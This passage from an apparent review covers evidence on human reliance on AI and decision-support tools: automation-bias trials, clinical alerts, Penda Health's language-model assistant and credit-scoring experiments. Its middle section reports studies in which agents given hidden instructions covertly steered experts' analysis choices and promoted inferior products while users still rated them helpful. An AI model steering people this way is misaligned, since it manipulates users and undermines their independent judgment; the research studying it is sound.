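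A later trial in Pakistan examined the danger of wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and their usual references. The researchers gave half of them unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of them consulted ChatGPT.

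Three other physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received the altered advice. The average score was 84.9 percent with unaltered recommendations and 73.3 percent with the planted errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1 percent with the errors.

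These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was still sound. If the sound advice worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three cases with errors must have been about 28 points. But few hospitals would keep a model that erred on half its cases. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong and each error did the same damage, errors would lower the average by 1.4 points. But physicians might be less alert to errors that rare, and each would then do more harm.

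The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage, though it did not prevent it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Many professional decisions have no answer that a researcher could mark as right. Analysts, for example, must often choose what to measure or which method to use when competent colleagues would disagree. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes the usual assumption that experts who hand the rest of the work to an AI agent still make these choices themselves. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption with a randomized trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

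Fifty professionals experienced in causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what, analyzed data from an invented farming cooperative. Some of its farms had joined a voluntary advisory service, and the board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4 percent. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs programs. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they had to make:

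| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in enrolled farms with changes in the rest | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | By production |
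| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

Each option was defensible, but according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each analyst and each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account, explains that hidden instructions had the agent argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed. Because the favored option was chosen at random, any general tendency to choose it must have come from the agent.

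On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favored 86 percent of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50 percent. Analysts whose agent favored an option were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than analysts whose agent favored the alternative.

Most of this influence came before analysts had taken a position. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77 percent of decisions. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they still switched in 60 percent of cases. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues combined, people adopted an AI's answer that contradicted their own only about a third of the time, even when the AI was right. The agent in the newer trial gave arguments,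 discussed them and did most of the work, and any of these differences could explain why people switched more often.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier leans alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent can thus influence a conclusion through the choices that lead up to it, even if the analyst resists its advice on the conclusion itself.

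Afterwards the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. The rest may still have known that it influenced them, because a professional who finds an argument convincing will normally give it as the reason, wherever it came from. Herdagdelen and colleagues accept that the analysts may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along with the agent.

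People also overlook such influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listed prices of houses. Those prices influenced experienced estate agents as strongly as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. An auditor who reads only the written justification will underestimate how much the analyst or estate agent relied on outside advice.

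### Why this differs from following wrong advice

The rates *a* and *b* in the reliance formula have no meaning without a right answer, so the analysts' choices can't count as overreliance. Choosing one defensible method over another wasn't a mistake, and it may even be sensible for an analyst with no preference to accept a well-argued suggestion and spend the time on something else.

The agent may also have improved the quality of the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6 percent of the analyses done with AI and 55 percent of those done without it. The median times were 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without it. But the comparison is weak because, according to 新智元, only eleven people worked without AI, and they had chosen to do so. The percentages amount to about three flawed analyses out of 50 with AI and six out of eleven without it. The people who chose to work without AI may also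 differ from the others in skill or habits.

The analysts lost their independence. Organizations often ask two people to examine the same question because agreement suggests that the answer doesn't depend on who did the work. Suppose two analysts use agents with the same leans, and each analyst follows each lean 86 percent of the time. If their decisions are otherwise unrelated, they will make the same four choices about a third of the time, compared with one time in 16 if they chose at random. A manager might take their agreement as confirmation when much of it came from the agents' shared leans.

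Agents have consistent leanings even without secret instructions. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. In ordinary use, the agent would therefore push most analysts in the same direction, whereas in the trial the coin flips spread its influence evenly.

An ordinary agent would probably push less hard than the one in the trial, which was instructed to argue for one side. The trial also covered only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had two years of experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. An effect as large as 72 points is unlikely to depend on the late registration, but it could well be smaller among people who know their subject and have settled views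 about it.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some of the 233 participants consulted an advisor with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. In financial decisions, this raised preference for inferior options by up to 38 percentage points, yet most participants still described the advisor as helpful. A reviewer could have caught this advice by comparing the products, whereas searching the farm analyses for mistakes would have turned up nothing wrong with the choices the agent had influenced.

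### Remedies and their cost in time

Checking takes time that people could spend finishing the work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less as a result. With 20 people the pattern is only suggestive, but it shows why an employer who counts completed tasks may reward the employees who are more likely to produce invalid solutions.

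Reminders, training and a second person are popular safeguards. Skitka tested them on the flight task with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid had no detectable effect. Telling students that they must check every message did not significantly help, and neither did adding a second crew member, which doubled the staff time. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, to represent a co-pilot's other duties. Only a short explanation of the two kinds of error helped. It cut errors of commission from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59 but did not reduce errors of omission, probably because it is easier to remember to check a message than to look for an event that nobody has announced.

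**Deciding before seeing advice.** People who record a view first can compare the advice with it. In Herdagdelen's trial, analysts who had already taken a side kept it in 40 percent of the cases where the agent disagreed, while analysts overall went against the agent's lean in only 14 percent. But the analysts were not assigned to take a side first, and those who did may have held stronger views. Deciding first may also replace overreliance with underreliance. Underreliance was the more common mistake in the experiments that Berger and colleagues combined.

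The time added depends on how much of the decision people make beforehand. If the analysts had completed the whole farm analysis alone, which took a median of 90 minutes, they would have lost all the time the agent saved. Writing down a preference on each of the four methods might take five minutes and would cover the choices the agent influenced most.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An explanation can make both right and wrong answers more convincing, so it may raise both *a* and *b*. Herdagdelen's analysts received plenty of explanation and reused it as their own. Explanations take time to read, and readers gain from them only if they also check them against the evidence. Explanations should therefore help most where that check is quick.

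**Confidence cues.** Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro's analysis either. A cue's usefulness should depend on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 150 of them wrong, and each answer takes three minutes to check. Checking them all takes 50 hours. If a cue marks 200 answers as doubtful and those include 100 of the errors, a user can check those 200 in ten hours and may catch two-thirds of the errors. A cue that shows 85 percent confidence for every answer saves no time, because it doesn't show which answers to check.

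**Step-by-step support.** A tool can help people through the parts of a decision they find hard, instead of proposing a finished answer for them to accept or reject. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their own experiments on both approaches in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*. People given finished recommendations became more overreliant over time, even when their sessions were short and spread over a longer period. Their overreliance was also much greater on difficult decisions, where they had little basis for judging the answer. Professional pilots told the researchers that they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also did not want to review each of its recommendations.

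In one experiment, pilots had to divert a flight to another airport. The hard part is gathering information from many sources, so the researchers built a table that kept the facts about nearby airports up to date and highlighted possible problems at each. Pilots accepted this support more readily than a recommended airport, relied on it less blindly, and took about as long to decide. They decided faster only when the table and the recommendation appeared together. Because they had already been following the relevant facts, they could tell whether the recommendation made sense without a separate review. Step-by-step support therefore need not slow decisions, at least when gathering information is most of the work.

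Zhang and Reicherts also tested the idea with language models. Participants chose investment funds to suit a given investor. One version of the tool recommended funds and explained each choice. The other asked participants to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they had overlooked. With the second version, participants built slightly better-diversified portfolios with fewer trades and seemed to feel more responsible for the result. With the first version, they tended to blame the AI when they were dissatisfied.

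But participants were evenly split over which version they preferred. Many found the direct recommendations more useful as a source of new ideas, and writing out a plan took effort. Comments could also come too late, after participants had decided what to do. Zhang and Reicherts think the best moment may be when a person has a rough idea but is still weighing it. The measured benefit was modest and came from an exploratory study, so the evidence for this approach comes mainly from the pilots.

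KIberblick reports a related proposal from Herdagdelen and colleagues that an agent present the best argument for each option or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. The trial tested neither change. If reading and weighing a second argument took three minutes, the four choices of method in the farm analysis would take twelve minutes longer, about half the time the agent appeared to save.

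## Trials in hospitals and clinics

Trials in working hospitals and clinics measure what a tool changes when physicians have a queue of patients and can ignore the tool for weeks. Participants in a laboratory have one task and few interruptions. Researchers usually give the tool to some clinicians and not to others, instead of assigning it patient by patient, because a physician who had seen an alert for one patient might remember it with the next. But patients of the same physician tend to receive similar care, so a trial with 100 physicians and 10,000 patients gives less precise results than 10,000 independent cases would.

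### Small gains in care, smaller gains in health

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients and nearly 11,000 clinicians. All the tools ran inside software the clinicians already used, and most prompted them to take a specific step, such as ordering a test, giving a vaccine or changing a prescription. The share of patients who received the recommended care rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6).

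In the median control group, 39.4 percent of patients received the recommended care, so a typical tool would raise the figure to about 45 percent, still less than half. The average gain was only 8.5 percentage points even when counting just the best result from each trial. Prescribing improved by 4.4 points and documentation by 7.1, though the margins of error overlap.

These are process measures, and a large improvement in process can produce a much smaller improvement in patients' health. If an alert leads physicians to prescribe a blood-pressure drug to 58 more patients in every 1,000, and the drug brings a quarter of those patients to their target blood pressure, about 15 more patients in 1,000 will reach the target, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. If the drug also prevents one stroke for every 50 patients who take it, the alert will prevent about one stroke per 1,000 patients, which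 few trials are large enough to detect.

Thirty of the trials reported yes-or-no clinical endpoints, such as reaching a blood-pressure target, bleeding or returning to hospital. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the trials ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.9. In the trials that recorded blood pressure, the lower reading fell by a median of one unit and the higher reading rose by a median of one unit. Kwan and colleagues conclude that the value of a small gain depends on how strongly the recommended step is linked to health. A few more vaccinations per hundred patients may be worthwhile across a whole population, but a small gain in a step with a weak link to health may not justify another interruption.

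### Why some tools do much better than others

The trials' results varied widely around the average. In the most successful quarter of the trials, recommended care rose by between 10 and 62 percentage points. Kwan and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between trials was not due to chance, so some tools did work much better than others.

Two features looked promising. Tools that made clinicians record a reason for refusing the advice achieved gains 4.8 points larger than tools that did not. This fits the agency theory, in which people who must explain a decision take more care over it or avoid decisions that need explaining. Tools that let clinicians carry out the recommended step directly, for example by placing the order from the alert, achieved gains 4.4 points larger than tools that did not. This fits the effort theory, since the recommended step becomes the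 easiest one.

Earlier evidence also supports asking clinicians for a reason when they override a tool's advice. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) compared 162 randomized trials and counted a tool as effective if it significantly improved the trial's main measures of care or health. Of the tools tested, 58 percent were effective. The odds of success were about eleven times as high for tools that required a reason. If a tool had an even chance of success without this requirement, it would have about a 92 percent chance with it, though the margin of error runs from 66 to 98 percent.

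Nobody assigned these features at random across the trials. Hospitals may require physicians to give reasons for rejecting advice mainly when they consider the advice most important, and physicians would probably follow that advice more often anyway. But an earlier review of 70 studies, *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005), found direct experimental support for requesting reasons, so the link is probably not entirely accidental.

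Later research has not confirmed the benefit of other promising features. In the 2005 review, practice improved with 30 of the 32 tools that ran on a computer, delivered advice automatically, did so at the time and place of the decision, and gave a recommendation instead of only an assessment. Roshanov and colleagues analyzed more than twice as many trials and found that neither automatic delivery nor good timing predicted success. Tools that gave advice inside electronic records or ordering systems did worse than others, perhaps because each message was one of many, and clinicians override most alerts in routine care.

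When Kwan and colleagues considered several characteristics together, only two still predicted larger gains, and neither was a feature of the software. Gains were 13.6 points larger in trials with children and 3.2 points larger in trials where few patients had been receiving the recommended care. Accounting for these characteristics barely reduced the unexplained variation. They describe the search for a worthwhile improvement as largely a matter of trial and error.

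Roshanov and colleagues found that the odds of a favorable result were more than four times as high when a tool's developers evaluated it. This may be because developers know best how to fit the tool into daily work, or because they are less inclined to publish a disappointing result. In either case, a hospital that buys the tool should expect less benefit than the developers' trial reported.

A simpler reason for small gains is that clinicians often do not use the tools. In *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022) found that only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported uptake, the share of opportunities in which clinicians used or opened the tool. Uptake in those 55 studies averaged 34.2 percent. In the studies that counted users, about a third of clinicians never used the tool.

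A small average gain could come from a fairly powerful tool that clinicians seldom use. If they use a tool in 34 percent of cases and it has no effect in the rest, an average gain of 5.8 points means a gain of about 17 points where they use it. This is only illustrative, because the two figures come from different sets of trials and clinicians may open a tool mainly when they expect it to help. But a hospital needs to know whether clinicians ignored the advice or never saw it, because the two problems have different remedies.

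Clinicians used tools more when the developers had first checked that the necessary patient data were available and sound, and when the project also dealt with other obstacles to the recommended step, such as drug costs. Physicians have little reason to keep opening reminders to prescribe drugs their patients can't afford. The design of the software did not predict uptake.

### Diagnosing abdominal pain

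Trials of decision support tools usually introduce other changes along with the tool. The best-known example involves a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, which F. T. de Dombal's group in Leeds first reported in 1972. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and signs on a form, and the program compared them with the records of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries to calculate the probability of each diagnosis.

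*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared periods before and after the program's introduction in eight British centers, with 16,737 patients in all. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the right diagnosis in 45.6 percent of cases before and 65.3 percent after. The share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent, and unnecessary operations fell by almost half. Deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.92 percent of patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

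Part of the rise in accuracy came from doctors giving an initial diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients without an initial diagnosis fell from 14 to 2 percent. Care may also have improved for reasons unrelated to the project. Comparing two periods cannot rule this out, although the mix of patients was similar in both.

Four of the centers tried to separate the computer's effect from that of the rest of the package. They divided 112 doctors into four groups, all of which used the forms. Some groups also had the computer, regular feedback on their own accuracy, or both.

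| What the doctors had | Right initial diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (the period before) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or more in every hospital |

The forms alone were followed by a rise of 11 points, and adding the computer raised the figure by roughly eight more. More than half of the gain therefore appeared without any computed advice, probably because a doctor with a form has to ask every question on it before deciding. In his review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), Graham Sutton criticized the design and reporting of the abdominal pain studies in general. He attributed much of the effect to structured data collection and some to feedback, and advised researchers to work on those instead of the computer.

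Sutton also had reason to doubt the program itself. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56 to 62 percent. The clinicians were right in 65 percent. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, the program had been right in 68 percent of the cases that doctors ran through it, well above the junior doctors' starting level. A program that helps an inexperienced doctor in one hospital may therefore do little for a better doctor elsewhere. Still, Sutton's dismissal is a little too strong, because the comparison in the four centers suggests that the computer added some benefit beyond that of the forms.

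An AI advisor that points out what is missing from a clinician's notes could provide the same benefit as the form without requiring doctors to fill one out for every patient.

### An alert that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

Tools can also fail by being too effective. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of an alert about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. At the hospital where Strom's team worked, pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians still prescribed them.

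The new alert was nearly a "hard stop". It blocked the order instead of only warning about it, but a clinician could get past it by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned half of nearly 2,000 clinicians to receive the alert, while the others continued to get the pharmacists' telephone calls.

The trial counted it as a success if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57 percent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 percent of the 148 control-group cases in which the alert would have appeared. The gain of over 40 points is larger than in almost any trial of an ordinary reminder. The response was best in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

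The hospital's ethics board was at first so sure of the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from anyone was fair. It approved the trial but required the team to check every month for unintended effects. The team found four patients whose treatment had suffered. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, should have received it to prevent infection but did not. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The records showed no infections or clots caused by these gaps, but the board considered the gaps serious enough to stop the trial early.

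Four patients is a notable share, because the alerts in that group concerned only 52. The measure of success also counted a cancelled order as the desired response even if the patient urgently needed the drug. In the reliance formula, the hard stop probably raised both *a*, the adoption of right advice, and *b*, the adoption of wrong advice. Whether it did more good than harm is unknown, because the researchers did not establish how many bleeds it prevented.

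Roshanov and colleagues also warn that asking physicians to explain why they rejected a recommendation frustrates them, and becomes dangerous when they accept one only to avoid the explanation. Hard stops are therefore safest when the advice is almost never wrong and physicians can quickly bypass them in exceptional cases. An AI advisor that comments on every kind of case will rarely meet that standard.

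### Fewer readings, more cancers found

Some newer tools also change who does the work. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two procedures. In the usual one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one radiologist read each of the rest. Radiologists using the software could also see the score and the areas it had marked.

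The new procedure reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. It also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, with almost no increase in false alarms. Hospitals had gotten much worse results with older mammography software, which only marked suspicious areas for a radiologist who still read everything. Most of the labor savings came from dropping the second reading when the software rated the risk as low, and radiologists did not need to read faster.

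Finding more cancers is an intermediate result, because some of the additional tumors might never have caused harm. The number of cancers that appear between screening rounds is more informative, since many of these are tumors that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the new procedure and 1.76 with the old. This showed that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse, but the difference was too small to show that it was better. The trial has not shown whether the new procedure reduces deaths.

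### A language model checks clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model in patient care more thoroughly than almost any other organization. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see patients with every kind of complaint, usually without a physician to consult. In 2024 Penda gave them a tool called AI Consult. When a clinician pressed a button, the tool sent the visit notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returned comments.

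*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined this first version. Over three months, clinicians used it in 46.8 percent of visits. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits and judged that the model's advice followed local guidelines in 99 percent, but clinicians changed nothing in response in 62 percent. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. They had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, but found that the tool had reduced the risk in only 118 cases.

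By these figures, clinicians were more likely to follow harmful advice than to let the tool correct their own mistakes. In some of the 67 cases, the clinician may have already intended to do what the model advised, such as prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic. The reviewers found no patient whom the advice had harmed. In its own earlier audit of 100 visits, Penda had found no harmful advice. That would almost never happen by chance if the true rate was near 8 percent, so the two sets of reviewers must have applied different standards.

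For the second version, Penda removed the button. The model now read the notes in the background each time a clinician moved on from a section such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green mark meant no concern, yellow offered advice that the clinician could open, and red opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits while this version was being introduced, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). They call this a quality-improvement study, but Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to receive the tool. The model ran silently for the other half, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

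A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 32 percent fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16 percent fewer in diagnosis (about 5.5 percentage points) and 13 percent fewer in treatment (about 7 points). Kwan and colleagues had predicted that clinicians' modest response to advice would limit even the best algorithms. The gains at Penda were indeed close to the older tools' average of 5.8 points, although the measures differ. But the older tools usually targeted one step, while the model at Penda reduced errors across every kind of complaint.

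The improvement also depended on persuading clinicians to act on the warnings. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance, and clinicians who could see the red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as those who could not. Penda then sped up the software, appointed respected colleagues to coach the others, and showed each clinician how they ranked on unresolved warnings. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20 percent, compared with 40 percent in the other group, although the clinicians who had ignored the most warnings hardly changed.

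The largest gain was in history-taking, which resembles what happened with the abdominal pain forms. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the physician raters saw only the notes, so a clinician who had always asked about vomiting but had only now begun to record the answer would appear to have improved. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it, and Penda had built the tool, so Roshanov and colleagues' finding about developers' own evaluations applies here too.

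Patients reported no clear difference. Eight days later, 3.8 percent of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, but about 60 percent of patients did not answer the call. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Those prescribed an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those given only appropriate drugs, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

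A randomized trial that measured patient outcomes began four days after this study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Six physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

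| | Study of the introduction (Korom and colleagues) | Trial with patient outcomes (Agweyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Encouragement | Coaching and individual rankings from March | No added incentives |
| Quality of notes with the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of a better rating about 70% higher for diagnosis and for treatment plan |
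| Patients, with and without the tool | Not feeling better: 3.8% and 4.3% | Treatment failure: 2.2% and 2.0% |
| Median visit, with and without the tool | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both groups |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23 percent lower. The two results can differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the tool group, while another had 24 and 329. Comparing the raw rates therefore partly means comparing one clinic's patients with another's, and the adjustment removes much of that difference. The margin of error for the adjusted odds runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not show that the tool prevented treatment failures.

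The trial could hardly have detected a benefit unless the tool was very effective. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. If failures fell by 13 percent, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would drop only to about 1.7 percent. By a later estimate, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on events as rare as hospitalization and death. Agweyu and colleagues can rule out a large benefit within two weeks, but not a small one.

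Clinicians again made limited use of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 in full and 573 in part, and the experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. In trials with written cases, physicians have likewise gained less from a model than its accuracy would allow.

The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower, although the rate of correct antibiotic use did not measurably change. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the tool. Visits were longer with the tool in the first study but not in this one, perhaps because clinicians had become used to it or because nobody was pressing them to resolve every warning.

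### After the researchers leave

The studies that Kouri and colleagues reviewed lasted ten months on average, and each of the Penda studies lasted about three. Studies of that length can show whether clinicians respond to a tool, but not whether they will still respond in three years. In the hard-stop trial, the response began to weaken within months.

Trials also provide help that hospitals may later withdraw. In the abdominal pain trial, doctors were encouraged to use the computer for some patients. They ran it themselves for 44 percent of those patients, and research assistants ran it for about 30 percent. Many of the doctors found it too slow when they were busy. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in northwest England introduced the same kind of system in 1987, but only two still used it for routine care after twelve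 months.

Trials provide even less evidence about clinicians' skill. At Penda, the share of visits in which the model's first response was a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among those without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the model pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned which details to write down to avoid the warning. Agweyu and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that long reliance on the model could weaken clinicians' reasoning, as the theory of technology dominance predicts.

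The later trial assigned clinicians afresh in the same network within days, so many in its control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. If they had learned from it and kept any of that skill, the difference between the groups would have narrowed, and the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect on clinicians who had never used it.

To measure clinicians' skill directly, researchers would have to take the tool away. They could switch it off for randomly chosen weeks after a year or more of use and compare the clinicians' unaided decisions with those of colleagues who had never had it. Raters would need recordings of the visits or independent examinations of the patients, because they could not tell from notes alone whether clinicians had given better care or only written better notes.

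## Experiments and natural experiments in lending

Researchers who study lending usually learn within a year or two whether a borrower repaid, and they can measure the result in money. Some have randomly assigned tools to lenders or applications. Others have used natural experiments, in which a rule or a company's policy changed for some loans but not others. Lending studies also show how people behave when their pay or costs depend on what a tool reports.

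### A trial in Colombian credit committees

According to agency theory, a score can improve a loan officer's work without telling the officer anything new. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested this at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes loans averaging less than $1,300 to small businesses without audited accounts. Its loan officers collect the facts themselves. For example, an officer may estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the average price of a meal. Such estimates are called soft information because nobody else can easily check them.

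A committee of three or four people, including the loan officer and the branch manager, reviews each application. It can reject the loan or approve it, often for a different amount. If it can't decide, it sends the officer back for more information or refers the application to a regional manager, whose base salary is four to eight times a loan officer's. Members lose little by doing either, because their bonuses depend on the branch's loans and on repayment, no matter who made the decision.

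In 2010 a consulting firm built a credit score for the bank from information already in the application files, including officers' ratings of how well organized a business seemed. For four months, a research assistant sat in on committee meetings at eight branches and used a random number generator to assign each application to one of three groups. In one group, the committee worked without a score. In another, it received the score at the start. In the third, it had to record an interim decision before seeing the score, and could change that decision afterward.

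| | No score | Score at the start | Score after an interim decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee reached a decision | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Average time per application | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Issued loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

Committees without a score left 11 percent of cases undecided. After adjustment for differences between the applications, scores reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points, or more than 40 percent. Referrals to regional managers fell by about half. Requests for more information fell by about a quarter, though the evidence for that is weaker.

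In the third group, committees made interim decisions before seeing the score. They reached a decision in 3.9 percentage points more cases than the control group, and the difference grew to 5.2 points once they saw the score. About 75 percent of the gain therefore came from expecting a score. If committees had needed the information in the score, they would have waited for it or often revised their interim decisions, but they almost never revised them.

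Paravisini and Schoar conclude that members already had the information they needed, and that knowing a score was coming gave them a reason to use that information. The bank did not tie pay to the score, so members were probably protecting their reputations. Members who praised a friend's weak business could expect the score to contradict them a few minutes later, while those who backed a difficult but sound loan could point to the score if the borrower later defaulted. The trial can't show whether the risk of contradiction or the protection from blame mattered more.

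The 75 percent figure is only approximate, because the margin of error for the 3.9 points runs from almost zero to nearly 8. Also, unlike the control group, members of the third group both expected a score and could still change their decisions, and people may commit more readily when they can back out. A fourth group that made interim decisions but expected no score would have separated these two effects.

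The control group's behavior raises another doubt. In the first month, the share of applications that committees decided was about 8 percentage points higher with scores than without. By the third month the gap had disappeared, because committees were deciding more of the applications without scores. Paravisini and Schoar think members had learned to work out the score from the file, in which case the trial's averages understate the effect. But members wouldn't be embarrassed in front of colleagues by a score they had worked out in their heads, so part of the original effect may have been reassurance, or committees may have become used to settling hard cases.

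The score lengthened meetings but probably saved the bank staff time overall, a saving that a study of meeting times alone would have missed. Committees spent about 0.76 minutes (16 percent) longer on each application, with most of the increase on applications that already took a long time. Over 100 applications, that adds about four to five hours of staff time for a committee of three or four, but the bank avoids between four and five unresolved cases. The score saves staff time if a referral or a second round of information takes more than about an hour in total, which seems likely when an officer has to visit the business again.

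Evidence that the loans themselves improved is weaker. IPA's *The Impact of Computer-Generated Credit Scores on Lending in Colombia*, a summary by the organization that ran the trial, reports no effect on default rates. Reliably detecting a fall in defaults from 9.5 to 8.3 percent would take roughly 9,000 loans in each group. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that had no scores. In the branches with scores, defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower and returns were 1.5 points higher, but with so few branches, either difference could be due to chance. The number of loans and the total amount lent did not measurably change.

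### Profit at a car lender

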